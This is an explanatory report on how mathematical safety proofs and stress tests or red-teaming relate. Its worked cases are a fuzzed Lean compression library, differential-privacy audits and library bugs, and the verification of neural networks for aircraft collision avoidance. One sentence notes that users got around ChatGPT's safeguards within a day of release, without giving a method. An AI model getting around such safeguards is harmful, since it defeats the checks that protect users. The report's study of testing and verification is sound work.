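# When Safety Proofs and Red-Teaming Disagree About the Same System

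## What a proof of safety and a stress test each claim

Engineers have two main ways to show that a critical system is safe. They can prove mathematically that it meets a stated requirement, or they can run it, try to make it fail and record what happens. Developers combine both kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They split that overall claim into smaller ones and support each with a proof, test result or operating record.

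A proof and a stress test can seem to disagree. In April 2026 a programmer tried to break lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof checker. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. The programmer removed the theorems from the code to avoid biasing the attack, then gave it to an agent running Anthropic's model Claude. The agent ran 105 million rounds of fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the agent found no memory errors in the proved code. It did find a way to crash the archive reader with a 156-byte file, and a memory overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code on which every Lean program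 runs. Neither bug contradicts the theorem, because nobody had proved anything about the archive reader and every Lean proof assumes that the runtime works.

### The parts of a guarantee

In this report, a guarantee is a proof that, under listed assumptions, a system meets a specification or fails it with at most a stated probability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving advanced AI quantitative guarantees built from a specification, a model of the world and a verifier.

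A robot arm that works beside people might be required never to move its tip faster than 0.25 metres per second (m/s). That requirement is the specification, the precise statement of what counts as safe. The environment model is the mathematical description of the world that the proof assumes. Here it has three parts: the speed sensor is never off by more than 0.01 m/s, the motor can add at most 0.02 m/s in one control cycle (a hundredth of a second), and braking never speeds the arm up. The controller's only rule is to let the arm accelerate when the sensor reads 0.22 m/s or less and to brake it otherwise.

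The proof is short. Suppose the tip is within the limit when a cycle begins. If the sensor reads 0.22 or less, the true speed is at most 0.23, and the motor can raise it to at most 0.25. If the sensor reads more than 0.22, the arm brakes and its speed does not rise. Either way, the tip is still within the limit when the next cycle begins, and since the arm starts from rest, it never exceeds the limit. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes this as the usual form of a safety proof. The proof rests on an invariant, a property that holds at the start, still holds after each step, and rules out a violation. A finite argument can therefore cover infinitely many runs without following any of them.

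The arm's proof is about the closed loop, in which the controller and the arm act on each other over time. A proof that the controller always outputs "brake" for readings above 0.22 would be easier but much less useful, because it wouldn't show what the arm then does.

The verifier, the program or procedure that checks the argument, is part of the trusted base, which is everything the proof assumes to be correct without proving it. For the arm, the trusted base also includes the compiler, the processor and the clock that starts each cycle on time. Verifiers do have bugs, and Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, fixed one in July 2026. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes how a malicious program could get Lean's core checker to accept a proof of a false statement, and therefore of any statement. A separately written checker did not have the flaw, which is a good reason to use two.

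Each part gives the arm a different way to hurt someone. If dirt pushes the sensor error up to 0.03, the sensor can read 0.22 while the tip is moving at 0.25, and the arm accelerates to 0.27. The proof remains valid, but its environment model no longer describes the arm. An arm moving at a permitted 0.2 m/s can also crush a hand against a table, which the specification does not forbid. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered this mismatch between the formal description and the real product a deeper problem than errors in the proofs. They expected better techniques to reduce the errors but not remove the mismatch, because a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, while people use the product itself.

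Some guarantees account for the probability that the environment model is wrong. In a simple version from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the arm's sensor has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of exceeding its error bound in each cycle, and an hour has 360,000 cycles, then the chance of overspeed in an hour is at most about 0.036%.

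### Passed tests and counterexamples

A stress test is any test meant to find failures in difficult conditions, by simulation, fuzzing, staged trials or attack. Red-teaming is stress testing by people or AI agents who act as adversaries and adapt to what they find. The goal of both is to find a counterexample, a specific input or run in which the system violates its specification.

"This arm never exceeds 0.25 m/s" is a claim about every possible run, so a single faster run refutes it, but even a million slower runs don't rule out a fast one. Kang and Kim trace the practical form of this point to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who remarked in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. They also prove the stronger result that, for a broad class of safety requirements, any automatic procedure that declares a program safe after trying a limited number of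 inputs will clear infinitely many unsafe programs, however cleverly it picks the inputs. The theorem concerns procedures meant to work on all programs, and it doesn't rule out proving a particular program safe.

Testing amounts to a proof only when it checks every state the system can be in. This is possible in principle because a real computer has finitely many states. But it is rarely practical, because n bits of memory allow up to 2ⁿ states and real machines have billions of bits.

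Few systems are expected never to fail. For the rest, a guarantee puts an upper bound on the failure rate, and a successful attack puts a lower bound on it, since the rate must be at least high enough to account for the failures that the attack produced. If a proof shows that the rate is at most 1% and an attack shows that it is at least 0.1%, the results are consistent and the true rate lies between them. They contradict each other only when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound.

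Even that comparison requires both numbers to use the same specification and the same unit, such as failures per hour or per attempt. They must also apply to the same operating conditions, meaning the range of speeds, weather, places and inputs the safety claim covers.

### What test results show about a failure rate

Tests can also produce an upper bound on the failure rate, though only a statistical one. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, since any larger p would make a clean record even less likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/n.

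Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 note in the *British Medical Journal*, recommended a rule of thumb of this kind to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. By the rule of three, 300 operations without a death exclude only death rates above 1%.

The rule requires impractically long tests when the target is strict. Littlewood and Strigini cite the best-known requirement in civil aviation, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Showing a rate of one failure per billion hours by testing alone takes about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on a single machine. Adding machines shortens the test but can still leave it far too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA describe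 a hypothetical system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. With ten copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure would be about 114,000 years.

The same arithmetic applies to cars, though less severely. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no worse than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They would need 275 million miles, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. It is easy to overstate what a shorter record shows. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car with a million safe miles behind it probably fails less than once per million miles. "Probably" is fair, but the formula gives only 63% confidence in that claim. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is three failures per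 million miles.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. An observer who starts with no prior belief about a program and sees it run for some time without failure should give even odds that it will run that long again without failing. Even odds of a billion more hours without failure therefore require a billion failure-free hours first. Anyone who claims more reliability than the test record supports is relying on other evidence, which could be a proof.

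When failures do occur, engineers need a range for the failure probability. They usually use the interval that Clopper and Pearson (1934) introduced in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*. Its upper end is the failure probability at which results this good or better would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the probability at which results this bad or worse would occur only 2.5% of the time. Two failures in 1,000 trials give a range from about 0.024% to 0.72%. Over many repetitions of the experiment, ranges built this way contain the true value at least 95% of the time. With no failures, the upper end is near 3.7/n, higher than the 3/n from the rule of three, which puts the whole 5% on one side. The Clopper-Pearson interval is called "exact" because its coverage never drops below the stated level, but this often makes it wider than it needs to be. *The cost of using exact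 confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes it as by far the most widely used exact interval and notes that some regulators insist on exact ones.

All of these calculations assume independent trials that resemble real use. Butler and Finelli point out that software does not wear out, and a program is either correct or incorrect. Its failures look random because its inputs arrive at random, so different inputs mean a different failure rate. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, so that data from earlier miles no longer represents current traffic. A contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers, writing in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* in December 2025, conceded that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong, but defended the calculations because a claim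 that fails even under ideal assumptions was far too optimistic.

Red-teaming does not meet the assumption. Attackers pick inputs they expect to cause trouble, and they build each attempt on the last. If 40 of 100 attempts succeed, it does not follow that the system fails in 40% of ordinary use. Nor do 100 failed attempts put a 3% bound on any failure rate, since the next attacker may be better. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although it had gone through months of detailed evaluation. Littlewood and Strigini were already wary of using stress tests as a measurement. An engineer can overload a beam and infer how it will behave under a normal load, but they argued that software has no comparable quantity to increase, and they saw stress tests mainly as a debugging aid.

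An attack can still give a sound lower bound on the worst-case success rate. If a tester fixes one attack in advance and repeats it against a system that makes random choices, the runs are independent and the Clopper–Pearson interval applies. The lower end of the interval is a lower bound on that attack's success rate, and also on the worst case, because a guarantee against all attacks has to cover this one.

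### Three kinds of disagreement

People say that a proof and a red team disagree in at least three situations, and each calls for a different repair.

Often the failure is outside the proof's scope. For example, a worker shoves the arm and it exceeds its limit, but the environment model didn't include shoves. Both lean-zip bugs are also outside the scope, since neither changes data that is compressed and then decompressed. The guarantee still holds, but anyone who took it to mean "this software is safe" assumed more than was proved. The developers then have to extend the proof, restrict the operating conditions or guard against the failure in some other way.

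A bound can also be too loose to be informative. Suppose the arm's designers can show only that the sensor's chance of exceeding its error bound is at most one in 100,000 per cycle. The same calculation then caps the chance of overspeed in an hour at 97%. A red team that makes the arm overspeed in half of its hour-long trials has shown that the machine is dangerous without contradicting the proof. The designers need a tighter bound, a better sensor, or both.

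In the remaining case, the proof and the stress test truly contradict each other. Both concern the same quantity under the same conditions, but the test's lower bound on the failure rate is above the proof's upper bound. For example, two failures in 1,000 independent trials give a 95% confidence interval whose lower end is 0.024%, which is compatible with a guarantee of at most 1% but not with one of at most 0.01%. The sample may have been unlucky, which more trials will soon reveal. Otherwise there is an error in the proof, the trusted base, the measurement, or code that departs from the proven design.

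## A privacy bound refuted by measurement

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics or machine-learning models based on personal data. The US Census Bureau, Google and Meta use it. It makes a good first case because proofs and attacks both quantify how much a published result can reveal about any one person.

### What epsilon and delta limit

The basic method is to add random noise, so that the result would look much the same with or without any one person's record. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record, and a randomised procedure M, such as a training algorithm. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

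Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε (epsilon) means strong privacy. At ε = 0.21, e^ε is about 1.23, so adding one person's record can make an outcome at most 23% more likely, apart from a small allowance, δ (delta). De Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* that a procedure can publish its entire database with probability δ and still satisfy the definition of differential privacy. Developers therefore keep δ tiny, often at one in 100,000.

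The definition also limits membership inference, in which an attacker looks at a trained model and guesses whether a particular record was in its training data. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker answers "yes". The true positive rate (TPR) is the chance of a "yes" when the record was in the data, which is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. The false positive rate (FPR) is the chance of a "yes" when it was not, which is Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. Putting these into the definition and rearranging gives

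(TPR − δ) / FPR ≤ e^ε.

This inequality holds however the attacker reaches an answer, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. With ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, an attacker who wrongly says "yes" 1% of the time can rightly say "yes" at most 1.235% of the time. An auditor can also use the inequality in reverse, by running an attack, measuring the two rates and calculating the smallest ε that could have produced them.

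### The audit of Backpropagation Clipping

The standard way to train a model privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is the change to the model that would affect its error on that example fastest. It clips every gradient to a maximum length to cap the sensitivity, which is the most that one example can change the sum of the gradients. It then adds noise in proportion to that cap.

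Backpropagation Clipping, a variant from 2022, does the clipping inside the neural network. It limits each layer's input to length C₁ and the error signal coming back to length C₂, so no example's gradient for that layer can be longer than C₁ × C₂. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a guarantee of (0.21, 10⁻⁵).

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested that guarantee in *Debugging Differential Privacy*. They took an image of a digit that was not among the 60,000 training images, gave it a wrong label and drew a checkerboard in one corner to make it stand out. They trained 100,000 models with this extra image and 100,000 without it. In their attack, they guessed that a model had been trained with the image if its error on the image was below 2.64. They made this guess for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of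 the others.

The raw ratio is about 28, but raw ratios can mislead. A single true positive with no false positives would imply an infinite ε. The auditors therefore used Clopper–Pearson intervals and took the ends least favourable to their own case, a TPR of at least 4,491 in 100,000 and an FPR of at most 274 in 100,000. The chance of data this extreme if either limit were wrong was below one in ten billion. The result is

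ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) = ln 16.39 ≈ 2.796,

which they report as ε > 2.79, some 13 times the claimed 0.21. Put another way, if the claim were true, an attack with an FPR of 0.274% could have a TPR of no more than 0.34%. This one had a TPR of nearly 5%.

To avoid fitting noise, the auditors trained 26,000 models to choose among 25 candidate images and another 2,000 to set the threshold, then discarded them all before the real test. Many audits skip this step. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, simulated audits of a mechanism whose true privacy level they knew. When the auditor tried many thresholds and reported the best one on the same data, a lower bound with a nominal 95% confidence was too high in up to 19.4% of audits, which could lead the auditor to accuse correct software of a violation.

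The code for Backpropagation Clipping averaged errors over batches of 4,096 images, so it divided each image's error signal by 4,096 before clipping it. One image could therefore move the batch gradient by the full C₁ × C₂. The developers had wrongly assumed that clipping came first, so they set the sensitivity to C₁ × C₂ / 4,096. With C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 0.01, the true sensitivity was 0.01, but the code added only enough noise for 0.0000024. Since the noise was 4,096 times too small, the true ε is probably far above 2.79, which is only what this one attack could demonstrate.

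The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise to match their theory. The added noise reduces accuracy considerably, so the method's reported advantage over competing methods must have come at least partly from using too little noise. The proof and the test truly contradicted each other because the code departed from the proven design.

The mistake also took little computing time to find. Tramèr and colleagues calculate that 1,000 models, about eight hours of work on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim at 99% confidence. A simpler check needs no attack. If each example can contribute at most s to the gradient, a batch of 4,096 can't have a gradient longer than 4,096 × s. The original code failed that check. The auditors knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes.

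### Thirteen violations in twelve libraries

Such mistakes are still common. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 privacy violations from an audit of 12 open-source libraries.

They examined more than the outputs, which were all the Backpropagation Clipping audit had used. Privacy software is often a long pipeline that cleans the data, runs several noisy computations, uses earlier results to adjust later computations, and then processes the answers. The final output can have so many dimensions that telling two versions apart takes too many runs to be practical, and someone has to design a good attack first. A successful attack shows that the pipeline leaks, but not where.

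Their tool, Re:cord-play, inspects the program's internal execution instead. It runs the program on one dataset and records every call to a noise-adding routine, including the input, settings, output and state of the random number generator. Then it runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, but returns the recorded outputs instead of drawing new noise. With the noise fixed, everything outside those routines should be identical in the two runs. If the program takes a different branch, private data has leaked into code that should not depend on it. The inputs to the noise routines may differ, but by no more than the declared sensitivity.

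Suppose a function counts the records, doubles the count and adds noise calibrated for a sensitivity of 1. On datasets of three and four records, the noise routine receives 6 and 8. These differ by 2, more than the sensitivity of 1 allows, so two runs are enough to prove the error and locate the faulty call, without a confidence interval. The method assumes that the noise routines are correct. For unvetted routines, a second version of the tool runs each one many times on the two recorded inputs and estimates its privacy loss statistically.

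Most of the bugs were mundane:

- SmartNoise removed outliers from a dataset, then computed a covariance from the original data with the outliers still in it.
- Diffprivlib, IBM's library, calculated a sensitivity in its linear regression from a feature's lower limit alone, when it needed the larger of the two limits.
- MOSTLY AI's engine could run two noisy computations on the same column but charge for only one, so that the real ε was twice the reported one.
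- The version of an algorithm called JAM in the Private-PGM library used too small a sensitivity, although the original research code had the right value.

At least one of the listed errors, a wrong formula in SmartNoise SQL, did not harm privacy, because it made the software fall back on a more cautious estimate than it needed. The list is not complete, since the testers stopped at the first bug they detected in each implementation. They found no bugs in the parts they tested of OpenDP, JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy, PipelineDP and Google's library, but that result applies only to the datasets and execution paths they tried.

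### A proof about the wrong mechanism

One of those bugs is in Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD. Cebere and colleagues objected that Opacus uses the size of the training set in its calculations as if it were public. In May 2026, Wang, Cui and colleagues argued in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the standard privacy analysis has the same problem.

After adding noise to the sum of the gradients, DP-SGD usually divides the result by the expected batch size, which is the number of records N times the sampling rate q. The original 2016 description of the algorithm and much of the software include this division. The proof covers only the noisy sum, and the divisor depends on the private data, because when two neighbouring datasets differ by the presence of one record, one has N records and the other has N + 1. If the divisor were a fixed public number, the guarantee would still hold after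 the division, because no calculation that ignores the private data can weaken it.

The attacker can detect this from the size of the noise. If one dataset has four records and the other has five, dividing by five instead of four makes the noise a fifth smaller. A model update has one noisy value for each parameter, and a hundred values are enough to measure the noise level to within about 7%. The leak therefore grows with the size of the model, but the standard bound doesn't depend on it.

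So the error is in the proof. Its steps are valid, but they describe a different mechanism from the one the algorithm specifies and the code runs. Littlewood and Strigini worried about this mismatch. Changing the code can still fix the problem, because the old proof applies again once the divisor is fixed and public. Cebere and colleagues recommend that users state the dataset size or, if it is private, release a noisy version of it and count that release against the privacy budget.

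How much this matters in practice is less clear. Wang and colleagues audited four published training methods and measured more leakage than the standard bound allows in all of them, but only for a single training step on datasets of four and five records. Their test takes too much computation to run on larger datasets, so for the full MNIST training set they rely on theory. The theory gives a noticeably weaker guarantee than claimed for three of the methods and roughly the claimed guarantee for the fourth, but a weaker guarantee does not demonstrate a leak. The analysis is also exact only when every record takes part in every step, and real training usually samples a small fraction of the records.

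### When an audit finds far less than the bound allows

Most audits, by contrast, measure an ε well below the proven one. Dorseuil and colleagues reran several well-known audits of DP-SGD with valid statistics. At a proven ε of 8, an attacker who saw only the finished model could establish an ε of about 1.1. In a different experiment, an attacker with access to every training step established about 5.4. The original analysis would have given 6.8 for the second audit, because it picked the best threshold on the same data it used to compute the bound. Across all the audits with this flaw, the valid bounds were 5% to 93% lower, so some proofs that had looked almost tight may be looser than people thought.

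A gap like this has two possible explanations. The attack may be weak, in which case a better one would find more leakage. Or the proof may be loose, in which case the developers could add less noise and get a more accurate model for the same privacy. They can't tell which from the audit result alone, and reducing the noise when the attack was weak would expose people's data.

The standard privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes that the attacker sees the model after every training step, although developers normally release only the final version. Audits of final models kept finding little leakage, so some researchers suspected that hiding the intermediate versions gave extra protection that the proof did not account for. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) showed that this is not true in general. The paper constructs an artificial loss function (the formula that training is designed to minimise)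 which makes each version of the model carry forward the evidence from all earlier ones. The final model then leaks as much as the whole sequence, and the measured leakage matched the theoretical bound.

That settles the question for DP-SGD with arbitrary loss functions, which is the case the proof covers. It does not show that ordinary models leak this much. Researchers have proved tighter bounds for some restricted kinds of loss function, and similar bounds may still be possible for the loss functions used in deep learning.

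Audits also give low results because training a large language model thousands of times is too expensive. In a one-run audit, the auditor instead prepares many test records, flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it, trains a single model and guesses the flips. If the training is ε-private with δ = 0, the chance of guessing any one flip correctly is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), or 73% for ε = 1. If the auditor gets 90 out of 100 guesses right, then ε is at least about 1.6, at 95% confidence. This bound is valid if the auditor fixes the number of guesses in advance.

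A low score means much less. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, illustrate why with three algorithms that have no privacy at all, in the sense that their ε is infinite:

- "Name and Shame" publishes one randomly chosen record. The auditor learns one coin flip for certain but has to guess many others blindly.
- "All or Nothing" publishes the entire dataset with a small probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. A single run will almost always show nothing.
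- "XOR" publishes only whether the number of ones in a list of bits is odd or even. Anyone who knows all the other bits can work out the last one, but the auditor has randomised all of them and knows none.

In each case, even the best possible one-run auditor does little better than chance. Audits with many runs don't have this limit in principle, because their lower bound approaches the true ε given the right pair of datasets, the right attack and enough runs. But "All or Nothing" requires many times 1/p runs. At p = 10⁻⁵, even the 200,000 models used in the Backpropagation Clipping audit would give only about two disclosures.

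### Machine-checked noise

Because testing is so unlikely to trigger these failures, there is good reason to prove the code itself correct, and the noise generator is the natural place to start. Textbook proofs assume the noise is drawn from the real numbers, but computers usually approximate those with floating-point numbers, which have gaps between them. In 2012 the cryptographer Ilya Mironov showed that these gaps can reveal the true answer, because some outputs can be produced from one answer but not another.

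SampCert, which de Medeiros and colleagues wrote in Lean, avoids floating-point numbers by using exact arithmetic to draw whole-number versions of the two usual kinds of noise, Laplace and Gaussian. More than 12,000 lines of proof show that the samplers produce exactly the intended distributions and that this noise gives the stated privacy. Amazon uses SampCert in AWS Clean Rooms, a service that lets companies analyse shared data. According to a June 2026 presentation on the Lean website, SampCert generates Gaussian noise more than twice as fast as Diffprivlib.

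*Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (2026) describes FPLINKO, a tool designed to check floating-point code directly by exploring every possible execution. In its two test cases, it should find a concrete counterexample for the textbook Laplace mechanism and prove that a mechanism designed to resist Mironov's attack is private.

SampCert still has a trusted base. Amazon runs a translation of the Lean code, and nobody has proved the translator correct. The translator is simple by design, with only four basic operations to convert, but testers should still compare its output with the original. They should also test the source of random bits and check whether the running time leaks information, since the theorems cover only the distribution of the outputs. The trusted base also includes Lean's proof checker, which has had bugs.

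Testing is needed more for the code that calls the samplers. Cebere and colleagues observe that most violations come from this code rather than the noise routines. For example, if the calling code declares a sensitivity of 1 for a count that one person can change by 2, a verified sampler will correctly draw noise at the scale requested, which is half the scale needed. Tools that prove whole pipelines private exist, but they usually require developers to rewrite their software in a specialised language, and few have done so. SampCert's proofs don't cover the calling code, but Re:cord-play can test it, on the assumption that the samplers are correct, which SampCert can prove.

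## A collision-avoidance network for aircraft

The first proofs about ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, covered only part of what matters, as SampCert's did. Researchers proved properties of the system's individual decisions and only later checked whether a sequence of decisions keeps two aircraft apart.

### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system of hand-written rules that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. ACAS X is the next generation, and ACAS Xu is one of its versions for drones. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how the designers of ACAS X replaced the rules with a table of numbers. They wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft move during an encounter, and assigned a large penalty to a collision and a small one to each alert.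 Then they worked backwards from the moment of collision, calculating the expected penalty for every action in every state. In flight, the system looks up its current state and picks the action with the lowest expected penalty.

For horizontal manoeuvres there are five actions: a weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second to either side, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second to either side, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. According to Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, the first tables covering all the combinations took up hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping entries that hardly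 differed from their neighbours reduced this to about two gigabytes, which may still be too much for certified aircraft computers.

Developers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 units and scores every action, and the system picks the action with the lowest score. Each network has about 13,300 parameters, and all 45 together have about 600,000, roughly a thousandth of the numbers in the two-gigabyte table.

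These networks are an early prototype, not a deployed system. The version of ACAS X that regulators have accepted uses the table, and Katz, Moss and colleagues mention neural networks only as a compression method that researchers have explored. The prototype is well known because it became a standard test problem for programs that verify neural networks.

### Properties of a single advisory

It owes that role to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which proved properties of networks ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. Each unit in these networks outputs its input if that is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise ("off"). Fixing which units are on makes the whole network a linear function, and a standard algorithm can then decide whether any input violates a given property. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. Reluplex starts without fixing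 any units and splits the problem into two cases only when it gets stuck on a particular unit. Often it had to split on only about a tenth of them.

The team checked ten properties. One concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching, and requires that the network never answer "clear of conflict", so that it always orders a turn. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours of computing. (The program used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle have spoiled a result.)

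Not every property held. One required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the team judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advisory. The fault was in the specification. Another failure was a real defect, an input for which a network's output did not match the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

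Each of the ten properties concerns a single output of a single network, and none implies that the aircraft stay apart. A proof of separation has to cover the closed loop of networks and aircraft. For example, a controller could alternate between weak left and weak right turns every second. It would satisfy the property that requires a turn when an intruder is dead ahead, yet the drone would fly almost straight into the intruder. The property also doesn't guarantee that the turn comes early enough, or cover what happens once the intruder is no longer dead ahead and a different network may be in use.

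Katz, Barrett and colleagues knew this and left the closed-loop question for later work. Three years later, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that the networks prevent collisions from every starting state. The existing closed-loop proofs were narrow. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer proved that a simplified system called HorizontalCAS was safe when both aircraft flew at fixed speeds. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues analysed the 45 networks themselves in ten chosen encounters, with a little uncertainty about the starting position, and all ten passed. One was a tail chase, with an intruder approaching from directly behind at 900 feet per second (ft/s).

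### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove safety for the full range of speeds and directions. They counted it as a collision if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation left. Their method has five steps:

1. Round the state. An extra step before each decision rounds the relative position to a grid of 500 feet, the speeds to 100 ft/s and the heading to 1.5 degrees. All states in the same grid cell then lead to the same advisory, and a single run of the network reveals which one.
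2. List the collisions. Four cells cover the possible positions, 11 the drone's speed, 12 the intruder's speed and 240 the heading. With five previous advisories, and with the aircraft either level with each other or closing vertically, that makes 1,267,200 cases.
3. Go back one second. For each case, the program calculates exactly where the aircraft could have been a second earlier if the drone was making a particular turn. It then runs the networks on every cell in that region and keeps only the cells in which they would have ordered that turn.
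4. Repeat. If the program runs out of earlier states, that collision cannot happen. If it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, beyond the range at which the system switches on, it has found a path from a normal start to a collision.
5. Replay the path on the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the counterexample is real. If they don't, the program halves one of the grid spacings and searches again.

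Bak and Tran prove that this process ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a collision in the original system.

Most closed-loop verifiers work forwards instead. From a set of starting states, they compute a region that contains every state the aircraft could reach and some they couldn't. If the region includes a collision, it may be a false alarm. The backward search is exact for the rounded system, and replaying a counterexample shows whether it also holds for the original one. Anyone can do this without trusting the search program, by running the networks from the same starting state and tracking the distance between the aircraft.

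The analysis assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeys every advisory instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Real flight is harder, so a proof of safety under these assumptions is less useful, but a failure is more serious because sensor noise or a slow response cannot have caused it.

### The tail chase

The first collisions usually appeared in less than a minute. In one, the system ordered a turn as soon as an intruder came into range at 1,113 ft/s, but the drone was flying at only 140 ft/s and didn't get clear in time. A longer detection range might have prevented the collision.

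A second case is worse, because the system caused the collision. The drone was flying at 114 ft/s (78 mph), and the intruder was approaching from behind and to the left at 1,100 ft/s (750 mph). One can calculate from Bak and Tran's starting state that if the drone had flown straight on, the intruder would have crossed behind it and passed about 4,250 feet away. The system correctly gave no turn order for the first seven seconds. It then ordered weak right turns for 47 seconds, followed by a mixture of strong and weak right turns. The drone turned almost 90 degrees into the intruder's path, and the two came within 254 feet of each other.

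This encounter is of the same general kind as the tail chase that passed the earlier closed-loop check, but with different speeds and a slightly different angle. It doesn't contradict the Reluplex proofs either. The dead-ahead property still holds, but it doesn't cover this failure.

A third collision took 159 seconds to develop, with the intruder flying at only 390 ft/s. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory jumped from weak left to strong right as the intruder's bearing passed directly behind the drone. The networks receive that bearing as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, so a tiny movement changed the input from one extreme to the other. Bak and Tran consider this a likely cause of the collision. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) suspect that the same jump causes errors in networks for HorizontalCAS. They suggest giving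 the networks the sine and cosine of each angle instead, because these change smoothly.

The results don't show whether the original table would have steered the drone into the same collisions. They establish that the prototype networks do.

### What random simulation found

Developers originally tested the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which were drawn from a statistical model of real air traffic and included sensor noise. Such a test estimates average risk, and engineers usually judge a collision-avoidance system by how much it reduces near collisions. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on that measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it.

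For a fair comparison, they ran simulations under the same ideal assumptions as their search, choosing speeds and directions evenly from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 with the vertical gap closing.

| | Same altitude | Vertical gap closing |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch of 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
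| Fastest drone in any simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest drone in a collision that the backward search found | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

When the aircraft were at the same altitude, simulation was enough to show that the networks are unsafe. When the vertical gap was closing, about seven of 150 million runs ended in collision. A tester who could run only one batch would have seen no collisions about 93% of the time. By the rule of three, a batch with no collisions supports the claim that fewer than two encounters per million end in collision, which is true here, but it does not show that the system never causes one.

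The simulated failures were also misleading about where the danger lies. Nearly all involved a slow drone and a very fast intruder at the same altitude, with average speeds of 133 and 998 ft/s. The backward search, a formal method, also found failures for drones flying faster than 500 ft/s, which an engineer who studied all 150 million simulated runs might have declared safe. Random sampling finds failures in proportion to the share of starting states that lead to them, and for fast drones that share is minute. The backward search starts from the collision, so it can find failures however small that share is.

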